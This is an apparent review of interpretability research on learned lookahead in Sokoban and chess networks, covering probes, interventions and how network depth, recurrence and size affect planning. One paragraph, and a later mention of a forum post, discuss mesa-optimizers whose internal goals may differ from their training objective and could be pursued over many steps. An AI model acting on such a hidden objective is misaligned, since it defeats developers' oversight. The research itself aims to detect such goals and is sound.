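# Network size, depth and recurrence as conditions for learned lookahead in game-playing agents

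## What lookahead inside a network is, and what it could cost

Chess programs have traditionally chosen their moves with a search procedure written by programmers. The program generates possible moves, follows each some way into the future, scores the positions it reaches, and picks the move that leads to the best one. A neural network can also play without such a procedure. A policy network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move after one forward pass, a single run of the input through its layers. Nobody builds in a step that considers the future, yet researchers have found networks of this general kind, playing chess and the puzzle game Sokoban, that represent future moves internally and use them to choose the present one, which is called learned lookahead. It is less clear how many layers, repeated passes and trained parameters this takes, or how much memory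 from one move to the next.

### Two positions

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gives the full rules of Sokoban. An agent moves up, down, left or right on an 8×8 grid that contains walls, four boxes and four targets, and it must push every box onto a target. Stepping into a box pushes it one square forward. If a wall or another box blocks the way, neither the agent nor the box moves. The agent cannot pull boxes. It receives a small penalty for each step, earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing a box off a target, and earns 10 for finishing the level. An episode lasts at most 120 steps.

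Suppose a box stands in front of a niche, one square deep, in the left face of an inner wall, and a target lies directly behind the wall, to the right. Pushing the box right moves it closer to the target but into the niche, with wall on three sides. The agent can't pull it out, so the level is lost, although the agent can keep putting the other three boxes on targets for another hundred steps. To win, the agent has to push the box up along the wall, then around its end and down the far side.

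The chess position comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). White sacrifices a knight on g6, and Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate, two plies (single moves by one player) after the sacrifice.

A heuristic picks a move from features of the present position without working out what follows. The heuristic "push the box towards the nearest target" loses the Sokoban level, and "keep knights away from pawns" misses the mate, but a trained network may have much better heuristics. After enough games, it could recognize this whole kind of attack and play the knight to g6 without representing a rook on h4. A rule against pushing boxes into niches would be even easier to learn. One right move is therefore no evidence of lookahead, and most of the work in this field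 goes into distinguishing lookahead from heuristics.

### Plans, search and planning

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions. Their definition of a *causally represented* plan is stricter and has two parts. Write z_t for the network's activations at time t (the numbers its layers compute) and s_k for a possible later state of the game. First, some simple model m, such as logistic regression, must recover the later action a_k from the present activations:

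a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k), on average over later times k > t.

Second, when a researcher changes z_t so that m reads out a different plan, the agent's actions must change to match that plan. The model m has to be simple because a powerful one could solve the level itself from the board information in z_t, and then the plan would be in m and not in the network.

In their definition, search requires more than having a plan. The network must generate several complete or partial plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes, and select the plan with the highest value. A network that only has a plan might represent only the route round the wall, while one that searches would also represent the push into the niche and reject it because it gave that plan a lower value.

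Bush and colleagues use a definition of planning that is somewhere between the two in strictness. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They don't specify how the agent must make these predictions. Older definitions in reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) require an explicit world model, a separate component that simulates the environment, which a single trained network lacks. Definitions in classical AI and neuroscience are closer to the one Bush and colleagues use.

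The middle condition, evaluation, is the hardest to establish. Bush and colleagues support it with cases in which the agent's plan first follows an attractive but infeasible route and then changes to a feasible one. An agent that evaluates plans could do this, but so could one that repairs a single plan bit by bit and never compares two. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an internal value attached to each plan, did not find one, and concluded with low confidence that their agent does not search. Jenner and colleagues tested only whether their chess network follows one line of play. Lookahead is a weaker notion that covers all these cases. It requires only that the network represent future moves and use them, whether or not it weighs alternatives.

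There is also a case for judging planning by behaviour alone. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) proposed recognising an agent that plans by whether it generalises across a huge space of situations, learns from relatively little data, and does better with more time to think. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly, merely because its mechanism differs. The mechanism probably doesn't matter for predicting scores, but it does for predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations, because a store of patterns and a procedure for working out consequences should fail in different places.

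Lookahead also matters for AI safety. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the name mesa-optimizer for a network that itself runs an optimization algorithm. Training selects such a network for good results, but its internal objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger said that the defining feature is internal search according to some objective. Lookahead along a single line of moves would not meet that definition, but it would be a component of such a search, and it would let a network with a wrong goal pursue that goal over many steps. Taufeeque and colleagues give this as a reason for studying a small Sokoban agent, in the hope that researchers can learn to read a network's goal directly.

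### Three budgets

A network's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Its serial steps are the layer applications that must happen one after another before it chooses a move. Some networks also carry state, meaning that activations computed for one move remain available at the next. Changing a network's shape changes its size, serial steps and state by very different amounts.

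On an 8×8 board, a convolutional layer with 32 channels holds 32 numbers for each square. It computes a square's new numbers from the old numbers on that square and its eight neighbours. This takes 9 × 32 × 32 = 9,216 weights, which the layer reuses at every square. A designer can add computation by stacking two more layers with their own weights, running the same layer three times, or widening it to 96 channels.

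| Network | Weights | Serial steps per move | Squares a fact can travel per move | Numbers it could carry to the next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 32 channels | 9,216 | 1 | 1 | 2,048 |
| Three different layers, 32 channels | 27,648 | 3 | 3 | 6,144 |
| One layer run three times, 32 channels | 9,216 | 3 | 3 | 2,048 |
| One layer, 96 channels | 82,944 | 1 | 1 | 6,144 |

(The counts leave out biases and the input and output layers, and the last column applies if each layer keeps its latest output.) The widened network has nine times the weights of the original, but a wall five squares from a box still has no effect on what the layer computes at the box. Repetition triples the distance without adding weights, but it forces the same computation on every pass, whereas stacked layers can each compute something different.

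A network that carries its state from move to move accumulates serial steps over a game. If the network in the third row keeps its state, its first move follows three layer applications and its tenth follows thirty. In chess or Sokoban the extra steps can come too late, because a plan completed by the fourth move doesn't help an agent that pushed the box into the niche on the first.

The main Sokoban agents are called DRC(D,N), for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. They have D stacked recurrent layers, which run N times per move. DRC(3,3) therefore makes nine layer applications in sequence per move, while DRC(1,1) makes one. Taufeeque and colleagues count 1,285,125 parameters in DRC(3,3) and 987,525 in DRC(1,1). The two extra layers account for the whole difference, at about 149,000 parameters each. If the first layer is the same size, more than 800,000 parameters in either agent lie outside the recurrent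 layers, so the total is a poor guide to how much computation goes into a move. Running the layers more times also adds no parameters, and Guez and colleagues note that DRC(1,9) has exactly as many as DRC(1,1). The largest network that Taufeeque and colleagues compare is a ResNet with 3,068,421 parameters, a feedforward convolutional network that keeps no state between moves.

At least one of these agents depends heavily on its state. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found 59 channels of a DRC(3,3) agent that hold its planned routes. When they erased what those channels had kept from earlier moves and let the network recompute them from the latest observation alone, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 remaining channels lowered it by only 10.5%. The number of erased channels does not explain this gap, because erasing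 37 channels drawn at random from the route-holding group still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

There is a general theoretical reason to count a network's serial steps separately from its size. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare many easy Sudoku puzzles with one hard one. The total work may be equal, but a solver can fill many blanks at once in the easy puzzles, while each blank in the hard one depends on others being filled first. They call a problem inherently serial if no circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows much more slowly than the problem does. Repeating a network's layers adds serial computation, but widening them doesn't. Extra width can sometimes make up for missing depth in a shallow network, though the width needed may grow exponentially.

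It is less clear how far this argument applies to Sokoban or chess. It concerns the worst case as problems grow without limit, and Liu and colleagues say that a parallel method may handle most instances that occur in practice, or come close enough to the right answer. They add that for problems harder than the polynomial-time class, the amount of computation becomes a bottleneck before the need to do it in sequence does. Sokoban on boards of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete, and almost all theorists believe such problems are harder than polynomial time. The theorems cannot settle the question for an 8×8 board with four boxes, which requires examining actual networks.

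### How to tell whether a network looks ahead

The simplest test requires no access to the network's internals. In a *thinking step*, the experimenter shows the agent the same position again and discards its action. A recurrent network still updates its state, so five thinking steps give DRC(3,3) fifteen extra runs through its layers before it has to act. If it then solves more levels, it had too little serial computation without them. This result would not show what the extra computation did, and the recurrent state might simply need a few rounds to settle. The test also cannot be used on a network without state, such as a ResNet, because such a network repeats the same computation each time it is given the same position.

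A *linear probe* is a simple classifier used to look for a particular piece of information in a network's activations. It takes activations g and computes a score w_k · g for each possible answer k, with weights w_k that the researcher fits to examples. In the Sokoban work of Bush and colleagues, the probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. There are five answers (four directions and "never") and 32 activations per square, so the probe has only 160 parameters and little capacity to solve the puzzle on its own. A control is still necessary. Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and Jenner and colleagues trained theirs on a copy of the chess network with random weights. The probe on the random network found the square of a future move 15% of the time, compared with 92% for the probe on the trained network.

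Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the network, which may never use it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of planning in language models, distinguishes representations that a probe can read from sites that causally affect the output, and reports that strong probe results do not generally imply a causal effect. A linear probe's failure is also ambiguous, since a network can store a plan in a form that no linear classifier can read.

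To show use, researchers *intervene*: they change activations on purpose and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues add the probe's own weights for an answer to the activations on a square, g′ = g + w_k, so that the network represents, say, "a box leaves this square to the right". Taufeeque and colleagues make the smallest change that lifts the probe's score to a chosen level α. For a probe with weights p,

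h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

which leaves the activations h alone if the score is high enough already. If the agent then takes the route that the researcher wrote in, the representation was driving its actions. The choice of α is delicate. A small value may do nothing, and a large one can throw the agent into random moves, which is why it matters whether the agent makes the *predicted* move and not merely a different one. An edit on one square can also fail because the squares around it still hold the old plan. And success shows that the agent follows its plan, without showing that it ever weighed another.

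*Activation patching* is an intervention that needs no probe. The researcher runs the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy of it, then repeats the first run with some activations replaced by those from the second. In the knight sacrifice, one could replace only the activations on h4, the square the rook will reach two plies later. If the network's preference for the knight move falls sharply, something stored at h4 was necessary for it. Jenner and colleagues measure the drop in log odds; a drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to about 18%.

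The test depends on how the copy of the position is altered. If it differs too much from the original, activations change all over the network and the swap reveals nothing about lookahead in particular. Jenner and colleagues therefore kept alterations that strongly changed the preferred move of their network, Leela Chess Zero, but hardly affected a smaller and weaker version, reasoning that a shallow heuristic would miss such a difference. This makes the test more specific to lookahead, but limits the conclusion to hard tactical puzzles rather than chess positions in general. Patching also takes a lot of computation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and the faster substitutes are less exact.

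### What a network can represent and what training finds

If these tests find no lookahead in a small network, the network may still be large enough for lookahead, because training may have failed to find weights that would produce it.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, address both questions for transformers that write out a search for a path through a graph, one step at a time. On the first question, they prove that for every k ≥ 3 a transformer with k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each step it writes. That is two steps with three layers, nine with six, and 129 with ten. The growth is exponential because each added layer can join stretches of path that earlier layers have found. If every point in the graph already holds a record of what lies within four steps, combining the records gives eight. The convolutional layer in the table gains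 only one square per application, so ten layers reach very different distances in the two designs. On the second question, they prove that gradient-based training finds a working search in a two-layer transformer, given carefully arranged training data, but this proof does not extend to the deeper networks that look further ahead.

A network can fail to learn a search that it is able to represent. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) gives a six-layer transformer a graph, a start and a goal, and trains it to name the next point on a path between them. When trained on ordinary random graphs, where the answer is seldom more than a step or two ahead, the transformer did badly on longer searches. The same architecture became almost perfect when trained on graphs built to make shortcuts useless and to spread the required distance evenly, so only the training data determined whether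 it learned to search. Training became harder again as the graphs grew larger, and adding parameters did not solve this.

A trained network may contain a lookahead mechanism and still play most positions by heuristics, which is why Jenner and colleagues claim lookahead only for certain positions. Finding lookahead is therefore more conclusive evidence about budgets than failing to find it. If experiments show that a small network looks four moves ahead, its layers, parameters and memory are enough for four moves. If they don't, the budget may be too small, training may have missed the solution, the positions may have been easy enough for heuristics, or the probe may have been applied in the wrong place. Training networks of different shapes on the same levels rules out some of these explanations. It cannot entirely rule out that training missed the solution, because depth and recurrence also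 make a network harder to train.

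## Stacking against repeating layers in the first Sokoban agents

Before 2019, researchers commonly got neural networks to plan by building part of a planner into them. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) did this for Sokoban with an agent called I2A, which contained a second network trained to predict the next screen from the current one and an action. Before each move, I2A ran this predictor several steps forward from every possible action, and its policy network used the imagined sequences to choose. I2A solved 85% of levels with five-step sequences and more than 90% with fifteen-step sequences. A plain convolutional network with three layers never reached 60%. Doubling that network's channels and hidden units raised the figure to 70%, a smaller improvement than the predictor gave.

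Two years later Guez and colleagues, another DeepMind group with several of the same members, left out the predictor and everything else designed for planning. They asked whether a general-purpose network with enough capacity would learn to plan by itself. Their best agent solved 99% of unseen levels. They also trained versions of it with the same number of layer applications, some with more layers and others with more repeats. Those comparisons are the starting point for asking how much network is needed for lookahead.

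### How a DRC computes a move

The agent receives the level as an image of 80×80 pixels. A level has 10×10 squares of 8×8 pixels each, and the outer ring of squares is always wall. An encoder of two convolutional layers converts the image into a grid i_t with 32 numbers for each square. The recurrent layers all keep this grid form, so every square has its own place in the agent's memory.

Each recurrent layer is a ConvLSTM, a convolutional version of the long short-term memory (LSTM), whose gates control what it keeps from one step to the next. Layer d stores two grids, a cell state c_d and an output h_d, again with 32 numbers per square. On tick n it reads the encoded image i_t, its own previous output h_d^(n−1), and the new output of the layer below, h_(d−1)^n. If u stands for these three grids together, the layer computes

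F = σ(W_F ∗ u + b_F),  I = σ(W_I ∗ u + b_I),  O = σ(W_O ∗ u + b_O)

c_d^n = F ⊙ c_d^(n−1) + I ⊙ tanh(W_C ∗ u + b_C)

h_d^n = O ⊙ tanh(c_d^n)

Here ∗ is a convolution over 3×3 squares, ⊙ multiplies two grids number by number, and σ maps every value to between 0 and 1. F sets how much of the old cell state is kept, I how much new information is added, and O how much of the result reaches other layers. Where F is 1 and I is 0, the stored number stays the same until the gates change. Where F stays at 0.5, about 0.2% of the original number is left after nine ticks.

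One tick runs through the D layers from bottom to top, and each layer has its own weights. Write s for all the cell states and outputs together, and f_θ for one tick. A move then takes N ticks:

s_(t,0) = s_(t−1)

s_(t,n) = f_θ(s_(t,n−1), i_t)  for n = 1, …, N

s_t = s_(t,N)

The first line makes the agent recurrent from move to move for every N. DRC(9,1) runs its nine layers only once per move, but it is still recurrent because each layer starts the next move from the state it held at the end of the last. After the last tick, the network combines the top layer's output with the encoded image, flattens the grid into a list and feeds it to a fully connected layer of 256 units. From these it computes a probability for each move and an estimate v_t of the reward still to come.

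Guez and colleagues added several shortcuts. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it reads the top layer's output from the previous tick, which lets information travel back down the stack. The encoded image goes directly to every recurrent layer and also bypasses them all to reach the output. Because a 3×3 convolution moves information only one square at a time, a step called pool-and-inject spreads a summary over the whole board. It takes each channel's maximum and mean over all squares, mixes these 64 numbers linearly into 32, and copies the result to every square for the next tick. If a channel marks the boxes that are not yet on targets, its mean gives every square the number of these boxes but not their positions.

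None of the shortcuts was essential. Without pool-and-inject, DRC(3,3) learned more slowly at first but reached the same final solve rate. Without the connection from top to bottom, its results varied more and its final solve rate was slightly lower. Passing information from square to square is slow but evidently good enough, and Taufeeque and colleagues later found that a trained DRC extends its plans this way.

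### Training by reward alone

During this training, the agent learned only from the game's rewards. It never saw a solution and was not rewarded for predicting the next board. Papers differ on the penalty for each step. Guez and colleagues give 0.01 and say they follow Weber and colleagues, who give 0.1. Over fifty moves, the penalties total 0.5 and 5 respectively, so an agent trained with the larger penalty loses much more reward by taking extra moves while it works out a plan.

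Training changed the weights in the direction

(g_t − v_t) ∇ log π(a_t | x_0, …, x_t),

where π is the probability that the network gave to the move a_t after the screens x_0 to x_t, and g_t is the reward that followed. A move that led to more reward than v_t predicted became more likely, and one that led to less became less likely. Later rewards counted for less, by a factor of 0.97 per move. In the unfiltered training levels the median solution takes 30 moves, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, and at that distance the reward for finishing keeps 40% of its value.

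The training algorithm also traced each result back through up to twenty moves of the agent's computation, or 180 layer applications in DRC(3,3). Training could therefore adjust what a layer stored on one move based on whether it proved useful several moves later, which is impossible in a network that keeps no state between moves.

### Nine layer applications in three shapes

DRC(3,3), DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) all apply recurrent layers nine times per move, but they differ in how many layers they stack and how many times they repeat them. The sizes below follow from the reproduction by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which each extra layer adds 148,800 parameters.

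| Agent | Layer applications per move | Parameters in the recurrent layers | Numbers carried to the next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(1,1) | 1 | 148,800 | 6,400 |
| DRC(2,2) | 4 | 297,600 | 12,800 |
| DRC(1,9) | 9 | 148,800 | 6,400 |
| DRC(3,3) | 9 | 446,400 | 19,200 |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | 1,339,200 | 57,600 |

Guez and colleagues found that on unfiltered levels, repeating a single layer nine times (DRC(1,9)) worked less well than stacking nine layers without repeats (DRC(9,1)) or repeating three layers three times (DRC(3,3)). DRC(9,1) learned more slowly than DRC(3,3) at first but ended at about the same solve rate. When they trained on the medium levels instead, DRC(9,1) again started slowly but then overtook DRC(3,3), reaching 94% against 91.5% after a billion steps. Bush and colleagues later trained DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) for a tenth as long, and DRC(9,1) again did better, solving 94.2%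 of unseen levels against 84.9%.

DRC(9,1) may outperform DRC(1,9) because its nine layers have their own weights and can each do a different job, such as finding the boxes, tracing routes or choosing the move. But it also has nine times the recurrent parameters and nine times the memory between moves, and any of these differences could explain its lead. DRC(1,9) has a further handicap. Its only layer is both top and bottom, so the connection from top to bottom gives it its own previous output, which it already receives, and this makes a good part of its few weights redundant.

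Guez and colleagues also replaced the ConvLSTM in DRC(3,3) with a simpler gated layer that has half the parameters and no cell state, while keeping the three layers and three ticks. The solve rate was very close to the original. Since halving the recurrent parameters and the stored numbers made little difference, it is less likely that DRC(1,9) fell behind only for lack of parameters. A still simpler layer, with a quarter of the parameters and no gates, trained unstably. They attributed this to the missing gates, so that result doesn't show how many parameters the task needs.

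The slow start of DRC(9,1) also fits the distinction between what a network can compute and what training finds. Guez and colleagues did not test why it learned slowly, but a plausible reason is that training has to get nine separate sets of weights to work together, and the top layer's output reaches the bottom layer again only on the next move. DRC(3,3) has only three sets, and each acts three times per move, so it has three chances to affect the outcome. Guez and colleagues used DRC(3,3) as their standard agent because it did well in every environment they tried, including a key-and-lock puzzle and a simplified Pac-Man.

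### Other networks on the same levels

Guez and colleagues trained six other designs on the same unfiltered levels. Besides I2A, two of them have planning built in. ATreeC expands a small tree of predicted future states. The value iteration network (VIN) repeatedly recomputes how good each square is from the values of the squares around it, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

| Network | Computation behind a move | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
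|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Three recurrent grid layers, run three times | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 27 convolutional layers, no state between moves | 14% | 96% |
| CNN | Nine convolutional layers, no state between moves | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Imagined sequences of 15 steps | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM(3,3) | Three recurrent layers without a grid, run three times | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Built-in tree, two or three moves deep | 1% | 57% |
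| VIN | Built-in value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The CNN applies as many layers per move as DRC(3,3) does after its encoder, and the ResNet applies three times as many, so the number of serial steps per move can't explain why DRC(3,3) did best. Its lead was much larger early in training than at the end. After a billion steps the ResNet solved 96% of levels, so a feedforward network can represent most of what the task requires, but it took far longer to learn this than DRC(3,3) did.

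The DRC does not owe its lead to size either. Guez and colleagues list 52,584,982 parameters for the ResNet and 2,042,376 for DRC(3,3), which would make the ResNet 26 times as large. But the ResNet is only 2.4 times as large in the reproduction by Taufeeque and colleagues, and the original team confirmed to them that some of the printed numbers were typographical errors. The ResNet layers that Guez and colleagues describe add up to only about 3 million parameters. The same calculation for the CNN gives exactly the printed 2,089,222, so that figure is probably right.

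Most of the DRC's parameters are outside its recurrent layers. The fully connected layer after the grid has 3,200 inputs and 256 units, which gives it 819,200 weights. In the reproduction, these make up 64% of the parameters in DRC(3,3) and 83% in DRC(1,1). The layer combines the individual numbers from all squares, whereas pool-and-inject passes on only a summary of them.

The flat LSTM shows how much the grid matters. Like DRC(3,3), it has three recurrent layers and three ticks, and its published parameter count of 2,152,992 is similar. But it compresses the encoded image from 3,200 numbers to 200 before the recurrent layers, and the entries in its memory don't correspond to particular squares. It solved 74% of levels, fewer than the CNN, which has no memory between moves. Recurrence and nine layer applications are therefore not enough on their own. The grid's advantage was smaller on five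 Atari games, where DRC(3,3) did significantly better than the flat LSTMs on two and about as well on the other three.

The low scores of the built-in planners are harder to interpret. The VIN has only 62,506 parameters, and its method suits walking through a maze better than pushing boxes. In a 32×32 maze, it solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for DRC(3,3), which overtook it only later, at 99% against 97%. I2A scored 84%, below its original score of more than 90%. Guez and colleagues attribute this to training on a fixed set of levels and to a predictor that had to learn alongside the agent. They tried 102 settings for the VIN on Sokoban, but they had tuned the DRC's settings on Sokoban too.

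A later agent weakens the case against built-in planning. In *Thinker* (2023), Chung, Anokhin and Krueger gave an agent a learned model of the game and let it learn how to search with it, using up to nineteen imagined steps before each real one. After 50 million steps it solved 95% of levels, against 93% for the original DRC. They still described the DRC as the strongest existing method in Sokoban, and thought this was probably because its design suits the game. The DRC has no built-in planner, but it updates each square from its neighbours by the same rule everywhere, which fits Sokoban unusually well because a square there changes only through what happens next to it.

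### Few levels, more boxes and extra steps

An agent that plans should need fewer training examples than one that stores patterns. Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,1) on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 levels and compared their solve rates on those levels and on new ones. With 10,000 levels, the gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) and 33.5 for DRC(1,1). This goes against the usual expectation that a larger network memorises more. The pattern was similar when both networks learned by imitating an expert's moves. Their errors on small training sets were similar, but DRC(3,3) still did better on new levels, so its advantage does not come only from exploring more successfully during training.

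The larger agent, DRC(3,3), also performed better than DRC(1,1) on levels with extra boxes. Both had trained on levels with four boxes. With seven, DRC(3,3)'s solve rate fell by 3.5 percentage points but stayed above 90%, while DRC(1,1)'s fell by 18.5 points. In experiments by Weber and colleagues, I2A's solve rate had fallen from 87% to 53%.

These results show that the larger agent learned something more general, but not whether this was due to its extra parameters, memory or layer applications. DRC(3,3) has about 300,000 more parameters than DRC(1,1), three times the memory and nine times the layer applications per move. DRC(1,9) has the parameters and memory of DRC(1,1) but the layer applications of DRC(3,3), so testing it would have separated the effect of layer applications from that of parameters and memory. The generalisation experiments used only DRC(1,1) and DRC(3,3).

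Guez and colleagues tested the effect of extra time by making trained agents wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. They ran five DRC networks on the same 5,000 medium levels, and the solve rate rose by about 5 percentage points. A flat LSTM with one layer and one tick did not improve. In their reproduction, Taufeeque and colleagues measured a gain of 4.7 points from six thinking steps and a slight decline beyond sixteen. They also found a gain in DRC(1,1), which is the right network to compare with the flat LSTM because both apply one recurrent layer once per move.

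The flat LSTM is a useful control because it should also have gained if any recurrent network needed a few rounds to fill its memory. But it was a much weaker player and may have had nothing to refine.

The gain from extra thinking steps also depends on the network's shape. Bush and colleagues gave their two agents five thinking steps on medium levels, which added 45 layer applications for each. DRC(9,1) solved 5.3% more levels and DRC(1,9) only 0.8% more. Too few repeats apparently did not hold DRC(1,9) back, since adding more hardly helped. It may have needed more distinct layers, more room to store intermediate results, or longer training than the 100 million steps it got.

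Thinking steps also take much less computation than an explicit search. Weber and colleagues found that a standard tree search with the exact rules of the game needed about 25,000 simulated moves per level to solve 87% of levels. DRC(3,3) simulates no moves explicitly and applies its recurrent layers 450 times over a fifty-move level. On the hardest levels, however, a small network guiding a conventional search can solve more than a larger network alone. Guez and colleagues report that DRC(9,1) solved 80% of these levels in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by the smaller DRC(1,1) solved 94% in ten hours.

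### Levels selected by a small network's failures

The three difficulty sets come from the networks. For the unfiltered levels, a program carves corridors into a block of wall by a random walk and places the targets and the player. It then puts the boxes on the targets and plays backwards, pulling them away, so that every level has a solution. It favors positions where the boxes are far from their targets and the player had to switch often between boxes. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2018), in *boxoban levels*, published 900,000 such levels for training.

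To make the medium set, Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer network, DRC(1,1), and cleared its memory before every move, which made it a small feedforward network. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a DRC(3,3) on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels and kept 3,332 new medium levels that it also failed to solve in ten attempts.

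Selecting levels that one network fails can exaggerate differences between other networks. Suppose the filter network always fails on the same 5% of unfiltered levels, and two other networks also fail on 5% each. If the first shares half of its failures with the filter and the second shares a tenth, they will solve 50% and 90% of the medium levels, even though they are equally good on unfiltered levels. Networks built like the filter, which are small or have no memory, are likely to fail on the same levels it does and so look worse than they are. The hard set is biased against DRC(3,3) in the same way, so results on it are not a fair comparison of that agent with DRC(9,1).

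The reproduction by Taufeeque and colleagues provides a check on how much this matters. When their ResNet and DRC(3,3) had each reached 97.9% on unfiltered levels, DRC(3,3) solved 66.6% of the medium levels and the ResNet 59.4%. Earlier, when both were at 95.4%, the ResNet was slightly ahead on the medium levels, at 50.0% against 47.9%. The lack of memory alone does not seem to bias the medium set much. DRC(1,1) did somewhat worse on the harder sets than the general trend would predict, as one would expect of the network most like the filter. However, its training was unstable in the reproduction and did not match the original learning curve, so the selection may not be the cause.

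The filter network raises a larger problem for the comparison on unfiltered levels. It applied one recurrent layer once and had no memory, yet it solved around 95% of them, more than the nine-layer CNN. Evidently, a well-trained network can solve most unfiltered levels with very little serial computation, so a difference of a few points between two designs may reflect how easily they train rather than how far they look ahead. The medium levels are a better test because a single pass through a small network is not enough to solve them, though the same property makes them a biased test. Extra thinking steps naturally showed their benefit there, since an agent that already solves 99% of unfiltered levels has only one point left to gain.

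### Behaviour without a look inside

Guez and colleagues did not examine their agents' activations, and each of their three behavioural signs of planning has another possible explanation. A convolutional network applies the same rules at every square, so good local rules would carry over to new levels and to seven boxes whether or not the network represents any future move. Such rules could also explain why the agents learned from few levels. The benefit of extra steps is the strongest evidence of the three, because a fixed rule that had already produced its answer would not improve by processing the same position again. But a network could use the extra steps to spread information about walls and targets across the board, then pick its move from a better representation of the current position.

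Some readers nevertheless took the result as proof that the agent was a mesa-optimizer, meaning that it searches for good outcomes according to an objective of its own. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, called it "the mesa-optimizer that Guez et al. (2019) found". The 2019 experiments did not test for an objective or for competing plans. Bush and colleagues noted that complex learned heuristics might explain the agent's behaviour. Bush's and Taufeeque's teams trained new DRC agents and used probes to find the plans inside them.

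## Plans found inside Sokoban networks of different shapes

Researchers looking for a plan inside a network first have to guess what form it takes. Bush and colleagues guessed that a network whose memory is a grid would store its plan as a grid too, with a small piece on each square. They tested for two kinds of piece. A square's *box direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and its *agent direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto it. Either value is "never" if no such push or step will happen again before the episode ends. Both values depend on the agent's later moves, so researchers can fill them in only once the episode is over.

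Together, the box directions on all 64 squares trace the routes from boxes to targets. They contain most of a solution but leave out some things, such as the order in which the agent moves the boxes. Researchers can look for them in any network that keeps the layout of the board, whatever its depth and whether or not it has memory.

### Reading the plan of DRC(3,3)

Bush and colleagues first studied a DRC(3,3) that they had trained for 250 million steps. It solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They recorded its cell states on 3,000 levels and fitted separate probes to each of its three layers.

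On most squares the right answer is "never", so high accuracy would mean little. They therefore scored the probes by macro F1. For each of the five answers,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the probe's predictions of that answer that are correct, and R is the share of squares with that answer that it finds. Macro F1 is the plain average of the five results. If the answer is "never" on 90% of squares, a probe that always answers "never" is 90% accurate but has a macro F1 of only 0.19.

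The probes on the network scored far higher than probes on the raw board, although each network probe received only the 32 numbers stored at one square. Adding the eight surrounding squares to the input improved the raw-board probes a lot and the network probes hardly at all. Evidently the network had already gathered at each square the information a probe needed about it. Scores were similar in all three layers, so Bush and colleagues suggested that every layer refines the same plan.

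They then gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, and read the plan in the top layer after each tick. The plan's macro F1 rose over these ticks. The plan may have been improving, but F1 measures only how well it matches what the agent later does, so an agent that settled on a losing route and stuck to it would also score well.

A comparison across training makes it more likely that the improvement is real. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them. Only the copies in which probes found well-formed plans gained reliably from the extra steps. But many other abilities improve over the same period, so the correlation can't show that the plans caused the gain.

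### Changing the plan

For more direct evidence, Bush and colleagues designed two types of level by hand, 25 of each, and rotated and reflected these to make 200 of each. In one type, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by a short or a long route. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route in both types. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

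| Layer changed | Agent takes the long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length worked surprisingly often, probably because disrupting the short route is sometimes enough when there is only one alternative. The box result at layer 3 is the most convincing because random vectors almost never produced it.

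Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on their own DRC(3,3), using 24,000 situations from ordinary hard levels. When they changed a box direction, the agent pushed the box the new way 49.3% of the time. It mostly did not follow changes that would obviously have trapped the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. The same two figures for agent directions were 7.1% and 20.7%, whereas Bush and colleagues had redirected the agent in more than 90% of their levels.

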